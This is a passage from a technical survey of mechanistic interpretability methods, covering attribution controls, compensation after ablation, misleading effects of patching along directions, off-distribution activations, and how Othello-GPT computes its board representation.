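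The first part of this reply does not answer the objection. The product is an estimate of the patch's effect, so the neurons with the highest products should have large effects whenever the estimate is reasonable. Selection alone can produce a large gap. Suppose the effects of Othello-GPT's 16,384 neurons are random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The 100 largest would add up to about 2.8. A random set of 100 would usually add up to something between −0.1 and 0.1, and the average over many random sets would approach zero, so the ratio of the top 100's total to that average could be arbitrarily large.

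The claim about sharper peaks is separate and more interesting, but choosing neurons whose activations change a lot may itself favour neurons with high peaks. Neurons with equally large changes but small gradients would be a fairer comparison.

The researcher also reversed the sign of the change and patched at the wrong position, and the effect shrank or reversed. These controls help rule out the possibility that any disturbance would produce the same effect. But any neuron with a high attribution score should pass them, whatever it represents.

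A stronger control gives the alternative explanation the same advantages as the chosen neurons.

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random neurons in the same layers | Any patch to this many neurons has the effect |
| Neurons with similar activation changes and output vectors of similar length | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
| The top neurons for an unrelated contrast, found by the same method | The method mostly finds neurons that influence many outputs |
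| Equally influential neurons that don't track the property | Influence, not the property, explains the result |
| The same neurons, with values from a different input | The content of the patched values doesn't matter |

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used several such controls on attention heads. Gemma 2 2B had to complete patterns of arbitrary words that followed either an ABA or an ABB rule. With ten examples in the prompt, it was almost always right. With none, it followed the ABA rule 1% of the time, as expected, since the prompt didn't indicate which rule applied. Patching in the activations of 16 of the model's 208 heads from a ten-example prompt raised this to 56%, while patching random heads outside the circuit left it below 1%.

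The most informative control changed the source prompt and kept the heads and the new prompt the same. The model tended to complete the new prompt with A when the source followed ABA and with B when it followed ABB, so the difference must have come from the patched values. Wessel also tried source prompts with entirely different words. Patching one group of heads from these prompts kept 73% of the improvement on ABA, so those heads carried mostly the rule and not the words.

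### Backup behaviour

Ablating a chosen neuron can also have little effect even when the neuron matters, because another component makes up for its loss, as in the OR circuit and with the backup heads described earlier. Later work found that such compensation is common.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole attention layers while a language model recalled facts, replacing their outputs with values from other prompts. After they ablated one layer, the direct effect of another attention layer often grew and made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and so rewards redundancy. The researchers also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of the model's most likely token. If an ablation makes that token less likely, these layers may lower its logit less, which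 also reduces the measured damage.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the same thing for single heads on ordinary text. It compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the amount the logit fell after ablation. If a head contributes 2.0 and ablation lowers the logit by only 0.8, the rest of the model has made up 1.2. The study ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens and examined the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, and the pattern held across model sizes and families.

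Even heads in the last layer showed this effect, although no later attention or MLP layer could respond. The final normalisation may explain part of it, because removing a large output from the stream can scale up everything that remains, even if no other component compensates.

A gap between direct effect and measured loss can therefore arise even when no backup has switched on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) distinguishes backups from counterweights, which always push against another component in proportion to its output. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 2 and adds 2 to the measure M. In one model, a counterweight always subtracts 0.6 times A's activation from M. In another, a backup adds 1.2 to M, but only if A's activation falls below 0.5.

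| Value of A | M with a counterweight | M with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0 (fully ablated) | 0 | 1.2 |

In both models, A's direct effect is 2 and full ablation lowers M by 0.8, so the usual calculation gives 1.2 of compensation. A's net effect is 0.8 in the model with the counterweight, but in the model with the backup A normally supplies the whole 2.0, so full ablation understates its role. Partial ablation distinguishes the two cases. As more of A is ablated, the drop in M grows proportionally with a counterweight, whereas with a backup it suddenly shrinks when the backup switches on.

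*Every Ablation Is a Dose* applies the idea to individual neurons in three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers ablated two neurons that support the model's verdict on a question. The score that tracks the verdict moved from −9.50 to −4.38, so the verdict weakened but did not flip. Ablating at twice the strength moved the score to 2.30, and at four times the strength to 7.14. In Mistral 7B, some neurons that had opposed the verdict or had no effect on it began to support it once the two main neurons were ablated. Tests on the intact model alone would have missed this support. However, higher strengths may push activations well beyond their normal range, so the recruitment of other neurons at those strengths may not reflect what happens in ordinary use.

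*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) turns this into a search for backups:

1. Ablate each candidate in the intact model and measure how far the output moves.
2. Ablate the main components for the behaviour, and leave them ablated.
3. Ablate each candidate again and measure how far the output moves now.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect grew between steps 1 and 3.

The researchers tested this on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had documented eight backups. They scored each ranking by the chance that it places a documented backup above another component, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Step 1 alone scored 0.603 and step 3 alone 0.758. Ranking by the increase in effect from step 1 to step 3 scored 0.941, because subtracting the first effect removes components that were important all along. A small effect in a single ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component is irrelevant.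 However, the search requires the researcher to know the main components already.

### Patching a direction can open an unused pathway

Ablation can hide a component's role, but patching can also make a component appear to have a role it normally lacks. This happens when researchers patch a direction that mixes several neurons. If h is the activation vector in the run that receives the patch, h* is the vector in the other run and v is a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

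h + (v · h* − v · h) v

Patching along a direction v leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to v unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to find a v that gives the desired output when patched.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead with a small network that copies its input x to its output. We can treat it as an MLP layer with two neurons, h₁ and h₂, next to a residual stream h₃:

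h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The input reaches the output only through h₃. Neuron h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Neuron h₂ is connected to the output but dormant, because it is zero on every input. We now patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| Patch | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ alone | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
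| h₂ alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both neurons | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 in the MLP | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| h₃ alone | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The value along the direction differs between the runs because of h₁, and patching it adds equal amounts to h₁ and h₂. The change in h₂ then reaches the output. The result looks exactly like a successful patch of h₃, even though the MLP layer normally contributes nothing and h₂ never equals 2 on any input.

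Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on IOI. They looked for a direction that records which of the two names comes first. To test the direction they learned, they removed the part that the next matrix multiplies to zero, then patched along what remained. Each of GPT-2 small's MLP layers has 3,072 neurons and writes to a stream of 768 numbers, so the matrix multiplies at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space to zero. The table gives the share of the logit difference between the names that each patch removed. A share above 100% means the model came to prefer the other name on average.

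| Patch at layer 8 | Logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect and the residual stream direction kept most of it, so they considered only the residual stream direction genuine. They acknowledge that the MLP layer may instead contain two real signals that normally cancel and that the patch separates. They think this unlikely because DAS found similar directions after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, and because near-perfect cancellation should be rare. They recommend searching in the residual stream and confirming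 a direction's role with evidence beyond its effect on the output.

### The replies

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that these are facts about how the network represents information, not illusions. Natural activations also vary along disconnected directions, so a good description of them will often include a disconnected part. To show that the test is too strict, they apply it to h₃, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Treating all three units as one layer, they find that the connected part of h₃'s direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20% of the full effect.

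That calculation uses a vector of length 0.45, but projecting onto a direction requires a vector of length 1. If we rescale the vector, the output moves all the way to 5 and h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their case. But the misleading direction also passes, because a network with one output has only one connected direction, so every test patches along it. The test works only if h₃ counts as a separate component. The connected part of (1, 1)/√2 is then h₂ alone, and patching h₂ does nothing. Makelov and colleagues accept that their argument depends on the boundaries between components being meaningful.

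The objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, on a task that GPT-2 small gets right more than 90% of the time, and Wu and colleagues treat this as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the share of the logit difference can mislead. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the patch has removed about half of the logit difference without changing the prediction. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because circuits often have several components carrying the same signal, so three patches of this size could change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may only have learned to produce that answer.

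Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest a simpler reference, the effect of patching the whole state. They prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the small network, patching the direction (1, 1)/√2 raises the output by 4, patching (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 4, and patching both neurons leaves it unchanged.

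DAS usually trains the patch to make the desired answer as likely as possible, which favours parts with larger effects than the whole. On a film review task, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a direction trained this way in Qwen2.5-0.5B, just before the output, had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Across 14 models, training the direction to match the whole-state effect instead removed most of the excess, which therefore came largely from the training objective. Even the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has some excess, since it removed 140.7% of the logit difference, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream.

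### Whether single neurons are exposed

Patching a single neuron can't create the misleading pathway in the small network, because that pathway needs one neuron's variation and another's output weight. The patch only sets the neuron to a value it takes on another input. If the neuron doesn't vary, the patch changes nothing, and if it is disconnected, the change doesn't affect the output.

Neurons that cancel are still a problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give the example

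y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

where h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so only h₃ and h₄ affect the answer. Take h = (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives y = 1, and patch in h₂ from (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives y = −1. The patched vector is (1, 3, 1, 1) and y is −1, exactly the output of the other input. A researcher would conclude that h₂ carries the information, although the model uses h₃ and h₄. They think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

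A group of neurons chosen for their large positive scores can have a larger effect than the whole layer, because the group leaves out neurons that push the other way. Circuits that omit harmful components have the same problem. In the earlier example with random effects, the effects of the top 100 neurons add up to 2.8, but those of all 16,384 would typically add up to between −1.3 and 1.3. Reporting the effect of patching the whole layer next to that of the chosen group would show this difference.

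### Activations the model never produces

In the cancelling example, the patch creates a vector that no input produces, because h₁ and h₂ are no longer equal. Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates, such as neurons, will do this for some pairs of inputs unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the axes. Suppose two neurons' activations always lie within a circle of radius 1. One input may give (1, 0) relative to the centre and another (0, 1). Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the second input gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Similarly, if one neuron responds to a square being "mine" and another to its being "yours", patching only the first can leave both active.

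They measured the shift for three methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching with a version of DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. In all three cases, patched activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They did not measure neuron patches, and the proof does not show how often these move activations outside the natural range or by how much.

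A shift can be harmless, for example when the next matrix multiplies the change to zero, so that everything after it stays the same. If later layers use only the sign of a value, changing it from 5 to 2 also makes no difference, even if 2 never occurs alongside the other activations. Whether a shift matters also depends on the claim, because a shift that leaves the output unchanged may still alter an intermediate layer, which would undermine a claim about that layer.

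Shifts are harmful when they activate a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three ReLU neurons, in which class A inputs activate the first or the second and class B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B input makes the network answer A, as intended, but through the third neuron, which no natural input activates. The same patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a separate context value normally has to exceed 1 before the network answers C. After the patch, 0.75 is enough, so a test using only low context values would miss the change.

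To look for harmful shifts, they suggest comparing the patched activation with its nearest natural neighbours from the intended class:

1. Use principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, to describe how those neighbours vary.
2. Project the patched activation onto these directions, and call the part left over the shift.
3. Add the shift to many natural activations, and check whether the output changes.

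A shift counts as harmless if it never changes the output by more than a small tolerance. The method is approximate and can miss effects that appear only in contexts outside the test set.

They propose adding a penalty when training a direction. For each patch, they average natural activations that have the properties the patched activation is supposed to have, and penalise its distance from that average. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the shift without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task where they trained on the penalty alone, the earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007 and accuracy stayed above 99%. Over 30 training runs, larger shifts went with lower accuracy on classes outside the training set, and the size of the shift explained 73% of the variation in that accuracy.

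The penalty treats harmless and harmful shifts alike, and a smaller shift can still activate an unused pathway. The penalty also works only for methods that learn what to patch, and patching a neuron involves no training. The practical options are therefore to choose input pairs with similar activations, measure how far each patched state lies from natural states, and check whether any later neuron is active that was inactive in both original runs.

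## Othello-GPT: how the model works out the board

Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, so it could in principle predict legal moves from patterns in the list without representing the board. Because a program can compute the true board after every move, researchers can train probes to look for the board in the residual stream and then edit any representation the probes find. Other researchers have since tried to trace how the layers compute the board, in a few cases down to single neurons.

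### Reading the board from the residual stream

Linear probes that classified each square as "black", "white" or "empty" were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then gave the probes a hidden layer. The error fell to 1.7% when these probes read the trained model's activations after the seventh of its eight layers, but stayed at about 26% on the untrained network, so the more powerful probe cannot explain the improvement by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in a nonlinear form.

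Whether the probes had to be nonlinear turned out to depend on the labels. Linear probes were enough when Nanda and colleagues labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. Suppose the residual stream stores two facts along separate directions. Let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let p be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × p = 1. A linear probe for colour would need am + bp + c to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Its values for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, so c must be positive. Its values for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No linear probe can meet both conditions, but a probe with a hidden layer can combine the two facts to recover the colour.

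Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same pattern independently. The table gives the percentage of squares each kind of probe got wrong after each layer. The nonlinear results are from Li and colleagues, and the linear ones are from Hazineh and colleagues.

| Layer | Nonlinear, black/white | Linear, black/white | Linear, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|
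| 1 | 11.3 | 24.3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 24.2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 24.3 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 24.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 24.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 24.6 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 25.1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 25.1 | 0.5 |

The linear mine/yours probe has a lower error than the nonlinear one after every layer. The error falls gradually from layer to layer, so no single layer computes the whole board.

### Editing the board

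To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues chose a square, chose a new state for it, and changed the stream by gradient descent until the probe reported the new state:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's error measured against the edited board, and α sets the step size. The edit changes the stream at the last token, starting at a middle layer and repeating at every later one. A single edit may not last, because later layers also use information it did not change. In one example, the next layer restored the original disc, and the change lasted only after further edits.

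Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with a single vector addition at each layer, x′ = x + αd, where d is the probe's direction for the new state. Both groups then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. For a board with N legal moves, they took the model's N most likely moves and counted the illegal ones and the legal ones that were missing. Every illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so each mistake counts twice. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means about one wrong move in every 20 positions.

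| Edit | Errors with no edit | Gradient descent, nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues also edited the stream to represent boards that no legal game can reach. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A model that had memorised which moves follow which sequences would have no sequence to match to such a board, so this is strong evidence that the predictions depend on the represented board.

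Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no visible effect, although the probes were most accurate there. The researchers suggest that the model finishes working out the board in the middle layers and that later layers use that version.

They also trained smaller models. One with a single layer and a single attention head still chose a legal move about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read much of the board from one-layer models. But editing the board representation in a one-layer model did not change its moves in the expected way, so the probes had found information that the model did not use. A four-layer model with one head per layer responded to edits much as the full model did.

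Even the full model may not always need the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were correct with the earliest layer at which all the legal moves were correct. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Most empty squares are likely to be legal moves late in a game, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the model's representation of the board still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, which suggests that the model uses the board alongside other methods.

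### Which squares are empty

Finding the empty squares is the easiest part of the problem. Once a square has been played on, it stays occupied, so the model only has to collect the earlier moves.

Nanda and colleagues showed that the first layer's attention heads do nearly all the computation that separates empty squares from occupied ones. A probe could tell the two apart with 76.8% accuracy before those heads and 98.9% immediately after them. The team also passed each move's embedding through the weights that a head uses to read and write. The vector that the best-matching head wrote for a move pointed roughly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862.

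*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces the individual components. When a move has just been played, the model marks the square as occupied mainly through the first MLP block. This block appears to have one "move detector" neuron for each of the 60 playable squares, which is active only when a player has just moved there. The search for these neurons had three steps:

1. For each move in one game, find the neuron that writes most strongly against "this square is empty".
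2. Check that its contribution is more than 100 times the average size of a contribution in the layer.
3. Check that it makes no large contribution at any other move in the game.

The same neurons marked the same squares in 20 other games. It isn't clear why the model needs them, because their input comes almost entirely from the move's embedding, which could point in the right direction by itself. The model may have them because it has capacity to spare.

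Attention handles older moves. One head copies the move played one step earlier, and another copies the move played two steps earlier. The remaining heads probably cover moves further back, but the analysis covered only these two in detail. The analysis also sorts five first-layer heads by whether they attend to moves an odd or an even number of steps back. Nanda and colleagues found the same two groups, though they number heads from one instead of zero. Since the players alternate, a head can collect one player's moves by attending to every second position, without tracking black and white.

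### Following one neuron

Working out who owns a disc is much harder than finding the empty squares. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* starts from a single example and works backwards. This part uses the model's notation for squares, where the letter gives the row, so B4, C4 and D4 run down the board from A4. Layers and neurons are numbered from zero, so L1N421 is neuron 421 in the second layer.

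On the sixth move of one game, a player moved to A4. After the first layer, a probe gave C4 about equal chances of being "mine" and "theirs" (the other player's). After the second layer, it correctly favoured "theirs". To find which component caused the change, the analysis projects each output onto the probe's "C4 is mine" direction, d. For a neuron, the contribution is

aᵢ (uᵢ · d)

The calculation is the same as in direct logit attribution, with a probe direction in place of a row of the unembedding matrix. The residual stream entering the second layer contributed −0.07, that layer's attention 0.19 and its MLP block −0.77. A few neurons supplied most of the MLP block's contribution, and L1N421 supplied the most. Whenever this neuron is active, its output vector pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

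The next step is to find what activates L1N421, by projecting earlier outputs onto its input weights.

| Source of L1N421's input | B4 and C4 occupied | B4 empty |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the move A4 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| First layer's attention | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| First layer's MLP | 1.12 | −0.58 |
| Second layer's attention | −0.08 | −0.31 |

In the first game, the MLP's contribution came mostly from L0N260, the move detector for A4. Two other neurons, which also push squares below A4 towards "theirs", supplied another 30%. L0N260 and the embedding together supplied about 60% of the input to L1N421, which accounted for about 37% of the change in C4. The move to A4 therefore explains 20 to 25% of the change through this route.

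A move to A4 might capture along the top row or a diagonal without capturing anything down column 4. The analysis used 50 games to test what L1N421 does in these cases.

| After the move to A4 | Games | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 are both "theirs" | 37 | Active |
| B4 or C4 is empty | 6 | Inactive |
| B4 and C4 are occupied, but at least one is "mine" | 7 | Active, so it pushes the board the wrong way |

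The neuron therefore follows the rule "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as theirs". D4 needs no check because it is one of the four central squares, which are never empty. The neuron matched this rule in all 50 games. When used to detect whether B4 and C4 are both "theirs", it had a recall of 1 but a precision of 37/44, or 0.84, because it ignores the colours of the discs. In the seven games where it was wrong, the model corrected the error in a later layer, usually by the fourth or fifth.

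When B4 is empty, the neuron L0N377 is active and reduces L1N421's input. Three first-layer heads detect whether B4 has been played. If it has, they send a large negative signal to L0N377, which keeps it inactive so that L1N421 can respond. L0N377 was active in exactly the five games where A4 was played before B4. In the sixth game with an empty square, that square was C4, and the analysis did not cover how the model detects this.

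Even for B4, L0N377 is probably only part of the explanation. The table shows that when B4 was empty, the direct contribution from the first layer's attention fell by 1.30, nearly as much as the MLP's, which fell by 1.70. The analysis attributes the neuron's inactivity to the MLP and does not explain the drop in attention's contribution.

All of this evidence comes from adding up contributions, without ablating L1N421, so it doesn't show how much the model depends on the neuron. The rule predicts that ablating L1N421 would make the probe less confident that C4 is "theirs" in the 37 games where the rule is right, help the model settle on the right colours sooner in the seven games where the rule is wrong, and change nothing in the other six.

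### A bag of heuristics

In 2024, the researchers who described this rule proposed that Othello-GPT computes the board by adding up many such rules instead of running one compact algorithm. Each rule would cover only a small part of the board and be right most of the time. The rule for A4 did not carry over to the equivalent squares elsewhere on the board. The probe's reading of a square also often rose and fell during the first five layers, as we would expect if many imperfect rules were correcting one another. However, the researchers could not rule out that the model also has a compact algorithm.

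The obvious program for Othello keeps a board and updates it after each move, but Othello-GPT has too few layers to do this for a whole game. Flipping the right discs requires the finished board from the move before, and in a transformer, information takes at least one layer to get from one position to the next. A model that worked this way would need about as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight. At each layer it can only use earlier boards that are still partly computed.

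The model represents some intermediate results. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes can detect which discs the latest move flipped, with F1-scores of up to 0.97. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those discs brought the predicted moves closer to those for a board where it had not flipped, reducing the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. Editing the colours directly worked better.

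### Copying colours from earlier moves

A bachelor's thesis project, described in a 2025 online post, used the "flipped" direction to explain what the attention heads contribute. Most heads attend either to moves by the player about to move or to moves by the opponent, and their attention patterns barely change from game to game. The researcher proposed that these heads copy the colour of each square from earlier positions, a mechanism called the Previous Color Circuit in the post.

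Heads that look back an odd number of moves have to reverse the label, since a disc that was "mine" one move ago is "yours" now. Roughly, the attention layer computes

colour now ≈ w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

where cₖ is the square's colour as represented k moves ago, written as 1 or −1 after any reversal, and wₖ is a weight. The weight is larger if the square flipped at that move and generally smaller for older moves. Suppose the stream wrongly represented a disc as white one move ago, with a weight of 0.3, but correctly recorded that it flipped to black three moves ago, with a weight of 0.6. The sum favours black by 0.3, so the error disappears. The MLP block then only has to add the discs that the latest move flipped.

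To test this, the researcher removed everything from the attention layers' input except four directions: "mine", "yours", "flipped" and the average stream. Over 64,000 games, the probe gave the same result on the new output as on the real output for 82% of occupied squares, and for up to 97% at some combinations of layer, move and square. Keeping only the "flipped" direction gave 77%. Guessing between two colours would be right about half the time, so the circuit captures some of the computation, but the researcher describes it as a rough approximation.

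The second half of the project tested the MLP blocks. If single neurons perform the flips, there should be neurons for rules such as "the latest move captured exactly two discs along this diagonal, ending at this square". The researcher found a neuron that seemed to fit such a rule, then searched for others:

1. Compute the difference in each neuron's mean activation between positions where a rule applies and positions where it does not, over 10,000 games.
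2. Assign the neuron to the rule if the difference is above 0.17.
3. For a given move, work out which rules apply and mean-ablate every neuron in the layer that is not assigned to one of them.
4. Check whether the layer still changes the same squares to or from "flipped", according to the probe.

In the early layers, this did no better than ablating every neuron. It did better only in later layers, possibly only because so many neurons there had been assigned to rules that most of the layer's computation was left intact.

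The researcher called this mild evidence against the idea that single neurons follow interpretable rules, and said a bug was possible. The result does not directly conflict with the analysis of L1N421, because the two tested different things.

| Claim | Test | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1N421 follows the A4 rule | Contributions to a probe direction, with 50 games to check the rule | The rule matches the neuron's activity in every game | No ablation |
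| Attention copies colours from earlier moves | Keep only four directions in its input, 64,000 games | Matches the real layer on 82% of occupied squares | The rest of the layer's effect |
| Neurons with exact flip rules do the flipping | Ablate all the other neurons | No better than ablating the whole layer, except in later layers | Looser rules, and groups of neurons |

L1N421 does not fit the 2025 rule format because it ignores the colours of the discs between A4 and the far end of the column. A model built from such neurons would fail the test, because the neurons that correct L1N421's mistakes might not qualify for any rule. Even in the example where L1N421 was the largest contributor, it supplied only about a third of the change. The 2025 result is therefore good evidence against a small set of neurons that each detect an exact capture, but only weak evidence against a large set of approximate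 rules.

### Circuits without patching

Neurons may also be the wrong units for this question. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) instead used features from sparse autoencoders in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained their own 6-layer Othello model with 1.2 million parameters, and trained autoencoders on its embeddings and on the output of every attention and MLP block. Some features represented the current move, the state of particular squares, empty squares or legal moves.

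Their method traces a feature back to earlier features without running the model on altered activations. This is simple for attention, because the output is a linear function of the input once the attention weights are fixed. For an MLP neuron, they use the same simplification as RelP. They write the activation as the neuron's input times a number σ between 0 and 1, and hold σ constant. A feature that adds v to the input then contributes v × σ to the activation.

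In one example, a feature in the second layer's MLP block recorded that a disc had just flipped. It depended mainly on three earlier features, which corresponded to three consecutive moves on squares in a line. First-layer attention supplied each disc's position and owner, and the MLP block acted like an AND circuit, responding when one player's disc lay between two of the other's. In another example, one head copied the states of squares from the same player's earlier move, while another copied them from the opponent's move and reversed the labels. The 2025 project later proposed the same mechanism for the larger model.

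The method never replaces an activation, so it avoids the unnatural states that patching can create. To check it, He and colleagues took 180 strongly active MLP features and compared the method's top five contributors to each with those found by patching that reran only the MLP block. The average overlap was 0.68, equivalent to sharing about four of the five. The method fails when an input matters because it switches a neuron off, since σ is then near zero and the neuron's contribution almost vanishes. It can then assign the whole effect to a constant term. The examples also cover only part of the computation. In the copying example, the three largest contributors accounted for a small share of the feature's activation, though most of the others had similar meanings.

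### Models that learn more than one game

Studying a model trained on one set of rules cannot show how much of its machinery is specific to those rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained models of Othello-GPT's size on mixtures of two games. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a capture flips only the two outermost discs of the captured line. A move to A4 that captures B4, C4 and D4 flips all three in standard Othello but leaves C4 unchanged in NoMidFlip. Many move sequences are legal in both games yet lead to different boards.

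The model largely shared one representation of the board between the two games. Probes for the two games had similar directions, and editing the residual stream with one game's probe changed the other game's predictions nearly as well as using that game's own probe. This held even for DelFlank, a variant in which captured discs disappear and a player can move next to any of their own discs. In a third experiment, both games had standard rules but one used a scrambled vocabulary. The two sets of probe directions looked unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.03, but rotating one set raised this to 0.98. Random directions reach 0.68 after the same procedure.

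The model uses a small additional circuit to separate standard Othello from NoMidFlip. Chawla and colleagues set each component's output to zero and measured how much less clearly the residual stream distinguished the two games. The fourth layer's MLP block had the largest effect (3.97). One attention head in the fifth layer had an effect of 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next strongest head in that layer. The MLP block wrote mainly to squares where the two games differed.

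They then steered these components on move lists that were legal in both games. They measured the share of probability that went to standard Othello, counting only next moves that were legal in one game but not the other. This share was 0.48 without steering, 0.68 when they steered towards standard Othello and 0.01 when they steered towards NoMidFlip. Steering the runner-up head had no effect. Removing the circuit made moves that were legal only in the wrong game about 100 times as likely. A test of overall accuracy would have mostly missed this, because the total probability of legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964.

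With DelFlank, by contrast, the model treated move lists that were legal in both games and ran past about move 12 as standard Othello from an early layer, because almost no random DelFlank game stays legal under standard rules for that long. After such a list, probes in the fifth layer recovered the standard board with 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Steering at the second layer raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%.

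These results make it less likely that the board representation depends on one set of rules. They give little evidence about whether the neurons that compute it resemble L1N421, because the study located layers and heads, not neurons, and used linear probes throughout. It also tested only one model size and only equal mixtures of two games.

### Shared structure among the probe directions

The standard linear probe learns 192 separate directions, one for each of the three states of 64 squares. Nothing in it records that "B4 is mine" and "B4 is yours" concern the same square, or that B4 is next to C4. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether the directions can be built from shared parts. Their probe learns a vector rₛ for each square s and a vector f꜀ for each state c. It also learns a linear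 map that turns the stream into a matrix B, and scores each combination as

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f꜀

With 52 numbers per square and two per state, this probe reached 99% accuracy using about 57,000 parameters, compared with about 98,000 for the ordinary probe. Compressing the ordinary probe to the same size gave 85% accuracy. The ordinary probe's directions could be recovered almost exactly from the new one. Roughly 60% of the nearest neighbours among the square vectors were neighbours on the board, many more than when the same kind of probe was trained on artificial activations.

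Editing the matrix B for one or several squares changed the predicted moves with almost no errors. The researchers searched for the best edit strength separately for each test position, so this result is close to a best case. They do not claim that the model stores the board as separate square and state vectors, and they did not study how its layers would use them. If neurons such as L1N421 write to these directions, the shared geometry does not mean they share a rule. A model could learn a separate rule for each column and still write the results into a common map of the board.

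## Othello-GPT: neurons that recognise legal-move patterns

To predict a legal move, Othello-GPT must work out the board and also find an empty square from which the player can capture a piece. The researchers who proposed the bag of heuristics trace their work on this second step to Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, and credit him with finding that the MLP block of layer 5 had a large effect on three adjacent squares in one game. In that write-up, Nanda compared the layers by projecting each block's output onto probe directions, without intervening on the model. But he also ran patching experiments, and one of them led to a single neuron that recognises a legal move.

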